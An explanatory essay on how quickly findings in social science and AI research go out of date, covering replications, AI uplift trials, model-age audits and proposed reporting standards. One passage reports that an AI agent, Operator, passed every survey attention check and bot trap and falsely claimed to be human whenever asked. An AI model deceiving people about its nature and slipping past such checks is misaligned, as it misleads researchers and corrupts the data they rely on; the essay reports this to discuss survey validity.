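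Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Peyton, Huber and Coppock ran 33 repetitions of 12 older survey experiments on Americans (*The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2022). The effects generally kept their direction and statistical significance but were somewhat smaller, possibly because respondents were paying less attention. Findings that held during a pandemic may also hold over a few ordinary years. However, the 12 experiments were not a random sample of social science experiments, and most had a good record before the pandemic.

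The firm Swayable tested American campaigns' advertisements in randomized survey experiments in 2018 and 2020. Advertisements that mentioned facts about a candidate tended to have stronger effects in 2018 and in the less prominent races of 2020, but not in the 2020 presidential race. The pattern held across two years for similar races but not across different kinds of race in the same year, so context seems to have mattered more than time.

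Munger and the sociologist Léa Pessin recently used AI-generated pictures of untidy rooms in a survey experiment modelled on one published in 2019 by Thébaud, Kornrich and Ruppanner. As in the earlier study, men were no less likely than women to consider a room messy, and respondents held women more responsible for cleaning it. But the new experiment did not reproduce the finding that women suffer greater social penalties for a messy room. Munger does not claim to have overturned that finding, and the new images may explain the difference just as well as the passage of time.

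Across these studies, the direction of an effect has usually been more stable over time than its size. Results also seem to last longer when they concern broad treatments, such as leaving a platform, or long-standing social expectations, such as those about housework, than when they concern adjustments to an algorithm that a company can rewrite. The record probably makes effects look more stable than they are, because most of the comparisons span only a few years and researchers tend to repeat experiments that worked the first time.

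### Trials of AI tools

In a trial of an AI tool, the treatment goes out of date. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methods of human uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task. The people change along with the tools, because they learn to use AI and come to rely on it.

The evaluation organization METR ran into both problems with programmers. In a randomized trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. METR's follow-up suggested that AI saved time, but in February 2026 METR said it could not rely on the results, because many programmers had kept tasks out of the trial that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

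Withheld tasks can hide an improvement in the tools. Suppose AI saves 40% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and none on the other half. If the two kinds take equally long without AI, the average saving is 20%. But if the programmer submits only tasks they would be content to do by hand, and these are all of the second kind, the trial will measure no saving. Comparing the same programmers in both years would remove differences between old and new participants but would not restore the missing tasks. The change from a slowdown to a speedup is therefore consistent with better tools, but the two trials cannot show how much the tools improved.

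Researchers have started to put the date of the models in their titles. METR called its first paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026. Hong's team gave 153 novices biology tasks in a real laboratory and found that access to AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of the tasks.

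The question was urgent because models were already doing very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial tested whether models with such scores could also give beginners practical help, and the models of mid-2025 largely did not. The laboratory work took place over the summer, and by the time the paper appeared the following February, developers had released newer models. METR observes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles.

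Readers can see from a date in the title that they shouldn't apply the estimate to later models, but not how far the estimate has moved. Measuring that requires repeating the trial with the same tasks and similar novices. The more lasting lesson may be that a model's high score on a written test is poor evidence of how much it helps a beginner at the bench, although the gap between test scores and practical help could also close.

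### Attention checks

The instrument that measures a treatment's effect may change even when the treatment stays the same. Some people who are paid to take online surveys rush through without reading the questions. Researchers catch them with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Other questions are meant to detect software, for example by including text that a program can read but a human cannot see.

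By May 2025 these defences were failing. In *AI as Normal Science*, Munger summarizes a report on Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites, presented at a meeting of American survey researchers. Operator passed every attention check in the study and gave consistent answers throughout an interview. According to the report, it made the traps meant to catch software obsolete. When researchers asked whether it was an AI or a human, it gave a false answer every time. Munger concludes that the validity of attention checks, and of particular survey providers, now changes faster than researchers can publish papers.

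The report shows what an agent could do in a test, not how many paid respondents were using one. But even a modest number of agents could distort results in a way that researchers mistake for knowledge decay. If a treatment changes people's answers by 5 points and has no effect on AI agents, a survey in which agents make up 20% of respondents will show an effect of 4 points. A researcher who repeated an old experiment and found this smaller effect might conclude that people had changed. Agents might also react to the treatment as their training data suggests a person would, which could make an effect appear to persist after it had disappeared among humans.

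## How published research on language models ages, and what Munger proposes

In *AI as Normal Science*, the 2025 essay that discusses attention checks, Munger also complains about research on the language models themselves. Since ChatGPT's release, he writes, social scientists have produced a huge number of studies announcing that it can or cannot do some task. He believes that very little of this work is relevant even six months later, because "the knowledge decays to zero too quickly". His example is a paper on one model's ideological bias. The paper takes at least six months to get from idea to submission, and then a reviewer objects that the new version is better, according to posts on X. Munger thinks the reviewer has a point and blames the institutions of academic publishing.

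Munger supports this with experience rather than data. Three audits from 2026, none of which cites him, provide some data on how capable the tested models were, how old those models were when the studies appeared, and how long scientists keep using a model as a research tool.

### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a database of scholarly works from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. To compare the models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but only the differences between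 scores are meaningful.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model each paper tested with the frontier model, the most capable one publicly available at the time of the test. In the September 2026 version of their audit, whose figures differ from those of the first version in May, the median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, while the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year. The median paper was therefore roughly ten months of progress behind the frontier, and the models in papers were improving about two thirds as fast as the best ones.

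These figures depend on when the tests took place, which most papers do not report. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Those papers are not a random sample (medical papers give a date far more often than coding papers), so 3.52 cannot be used as a corrected figure for the whole literature. But it suggests that researchers may choose more up-to-date models than the main estimate indicates.

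The missing dates matter less to someone reading a new paper. With no assumed delay, the calculation compares nearly every tested model with the best one available on the day of publication. The resulting gap of 14.84 points, or about fourteen months of progress, is therefore a fair estimate of how far behind the evidence is when it appears. It remains uncertain how much of the delay comes from testing old models and how much from slow publication.

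Vague reporting also affects the result. When a paper said only that it had tested "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it meant a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they instead inferred the version from the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01.

### The age of a model and the currency of a claim

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured model age, the time between a model's release and the appearance of a study that tests it. The newest model tested had a median age of 395 days in 25 journal articles and 56 days in 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. This difference fits Munger's complaint about journals. However, Iacono chose the audit's 40 studies to cover a wide range of tasks and was the only coder, so the figures describe only those studies. Some preprints also tested only older models. In three posted on the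 same day in July 2026, the newest model was between 455 and 722 days old.

Gringras and Salahshoor report that Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif examined a larger sample, of 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, and found that model age was increasing.

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from claim currency, which is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will always be true if it was true at the time, but "Large language models achieve 68%" may become false with the next release. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than only the models tested. Authors could therefore prevent some of the decay that Munger describes just by wording their conclusions more carefully. That would not fully address his complaint,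 though, because a true statement about a model that nobody uses any more may still be useless.

### How long scientists use a model

Scientists also use language models as research instruments, for example to classify documents or simulate survey respondents. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of a model typically rose, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while those released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. Among the 57 models with an identifiable peak, the time to peak was 27% shorter for each later release year.

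The method could produce some of this shortening. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, and the data end in 2025, so a 2019 model could be included if it peaked after five years, but a 2023 model only if it peaked within about two. If this excluded recent models with long lives, the recent models that remained would be unusually short-lived.

Trišović classified only three models as still rising, which limits this concern. The reduction per release year also persisted in more restricted samples, at 27.2% among models with at least two years of possible observation, 23.5% among those with at least three and 17.9% among those with at least four. Trišović argues that an effect caused purely by the exclusions would have fallen towards zero. This is persuasive about the direction of the effect, but the estimate did shrink by about a third, and even in the most restricted group the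 oldest models had two more years in which to peak late. Each curve for the 2023 models rests on only three yearly counts. The shortening is probably real, but the 27% figure is less certain.

Even a year and a half is much longer than Munger's six months, so a model can remain useful as an instrument after studies of its abilities are no longer interesting. But published use lags behind actual use, and scientists may have moved on to another model before the peak in its use appears in print.

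### What an old result can still show

None of the three audits repeated old studies on newer models, so they do not show how many conclusions have stopped being true. Gringras and Salahshoor did check whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, as would be expected if outdated models were the main reason for negative findings. The difference was small and not statistically significant.

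Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that one success is enough to show that a language model can do a task, whereas one failure shows much less, because the cause may be the particular model, its safety training or a badly written prompt. A claim that ChatGPT can do something therefore tends to remain true and become unremarkable, while a claim that it can't may become false. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, OpenAI reported scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although Iacono warns that the test conditions also changed. Argyle and colleagues share Munger's impatience with isolated demonstrations, which they regard as facts that become scientific knowledge only when researchers explain why a model succeeds or fails and under what conditions.

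However, a model that is better in general may not be better at a particular task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could identify the better of two proposals for AI safety research, as judged by experienced researchers, across 92 pairs. In August 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

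High scores on general tests were therefore a poor reason to assume that a model could judge research proposals. The test of that ability is too small to rank the models, since each score had a margin of error of about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found that AI trails humans in choosing what to research. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the choices of human research communities. The proposals fell well short of matching those choices, mainly because the agents were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

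Claims about people may also last longer than capability scores. Iacono expects findings about trust, learning and the adoption of AI at work to last longer, but presents this as a proposal that still needs testing. One of Munger's own studies shows why it may not always hold. He and Sarah Rajtmajer's team at Penn State surveyed academics, randomly assigning them questionnaires that referred throughout to either "AI" or "machine learning". PhD students were more accepting of AI in their research area than professors were, while acceptance of machine learning did not differ by rank. Munger says these numbers have limited temporal validity and are more valuable when combined with interviews about what people think of the technologies.

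### Description and the journal's policy

Munger's main remedy is more quantitative description, which he can encourage as a co-editor of the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*. In 2025 the editors adopted a policy on language model research, asking for studies of who uses the models, how people behave when talking to them, and what the models produce in response to real users' requests. They will consider an LLM audit, in which researchers send their own prompts and analyse the answers, only if it makes a substantial comparison between models or, ideally, between places or times. Munger is most interested in comparisons over time and calls it "absurd" to publish an audit of a single moment.

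The policy combines a concern about time with a concern about audience. Munger doesn't care what a model writes if only researchers will ever read it, and he would have the same objection even if models never changed. The rule about comparisons also does little for temporal validity when the comparison is between models, since an audit of five models in March may be out of date for all five by December. A single survey of chatbot users fits the policy but will also age. However, researchers can often repeat descriptive work cheaply. Last year's survey may be a poor guide to the present, but researchers still need it to work out how fast things are changing.

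*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, makes the kind of comparison Munger wants. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose. Trišović cites the study as evidence that a model's behaviour can drift within three months. Anyone who relied on the March result alone would have been wrong about the June version, although the product's name had not changed. The study meets the policy's demand for variation over time and between models, but accuracy on prime numbers is weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

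A serious disadvantage of studying only real conversations is that it can miss rare harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including a case, yet a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Researchers could find the behaviour much sooner by writing prompts designed to provoke it, and they could do this before the model's release, when it has no users to study. If the developer fixed the problem as a result, the audit would have been useful even though its findings no longer described the model.

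Munger concedes that computer scientists and linguists may have good reason to study answers to artificial prompts when diagnosing an algorithm. This is a reasonable defence of a digital media journal's policy, but it also means that his remark about absurdity is too sweeping as a judgement on audits in general. He also wants political scientists to learn from computer scientists, who share data and code and compete on public benchmarks. He thinks political scientists have accepted the sharing but should use more benchmarks, which would regularly measure things like survey quality. They would then have to deal with Goodhart's law, as AI researchers do.

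### What papers should report

Three of these works propose reporting standards for studies of language models.

| | Argyle and colleagues | Gringras and Salahshoor | Iacono |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Format** | minimum of five items | checklist of 13 items | six practices |
| **Model and test date** | both | both | both |
| **Test conditions** | access method, all settings, full prompts | access method, reasoning mode, tools, prompting strategy, sampling settings | access route, system prompt, reasoning effort, tools, sampling settings |
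| **Scope of the claim** | not in the minimum | must fit the model tested | must say how current the claim needs to be |
| **Newer models** | not in the minimum | no update required | a note at acceptance and, for some claims, a partial rerun |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items from their checklist, VERSIO-AI: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to assess, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The three items don't include the test date, although a separate specification of the checklist makes the version and the date the essential items. The specification seems the better choice, since missing dates caused much of the uncertainty in their own audit.

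Readers can tell from a version and a date how old the evidence is, but not whether the conclusion still holds. Under Iacono's practices, authors would also list the important models released since their tests when a journal accepts their paper, and explain which conclusions those models might affect. That would answer the reviewer in Munger's example without restarting the study. If a claim is important and likely to change, the authors would also rerun a small, preselected set of cases on a newer model and publish the results as a dated supplement. Only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit clearly included updated evidence from a successor model.

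Nobody has established how well such small reruns predict the result of a full one, and the choice of cases can bias them. If authors retested only the questions the old model got wrong, the new model could not score worse, and they would miss any decline like GPT-4's on prime numbers. They may also need to rerun the old model to check that a difference comes from the model and not from a change in their own procedure. Trišović points out that researchers can keep running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, indefinitely. A company can withdraw a closed model or change it without notice, and that check is then impossible.
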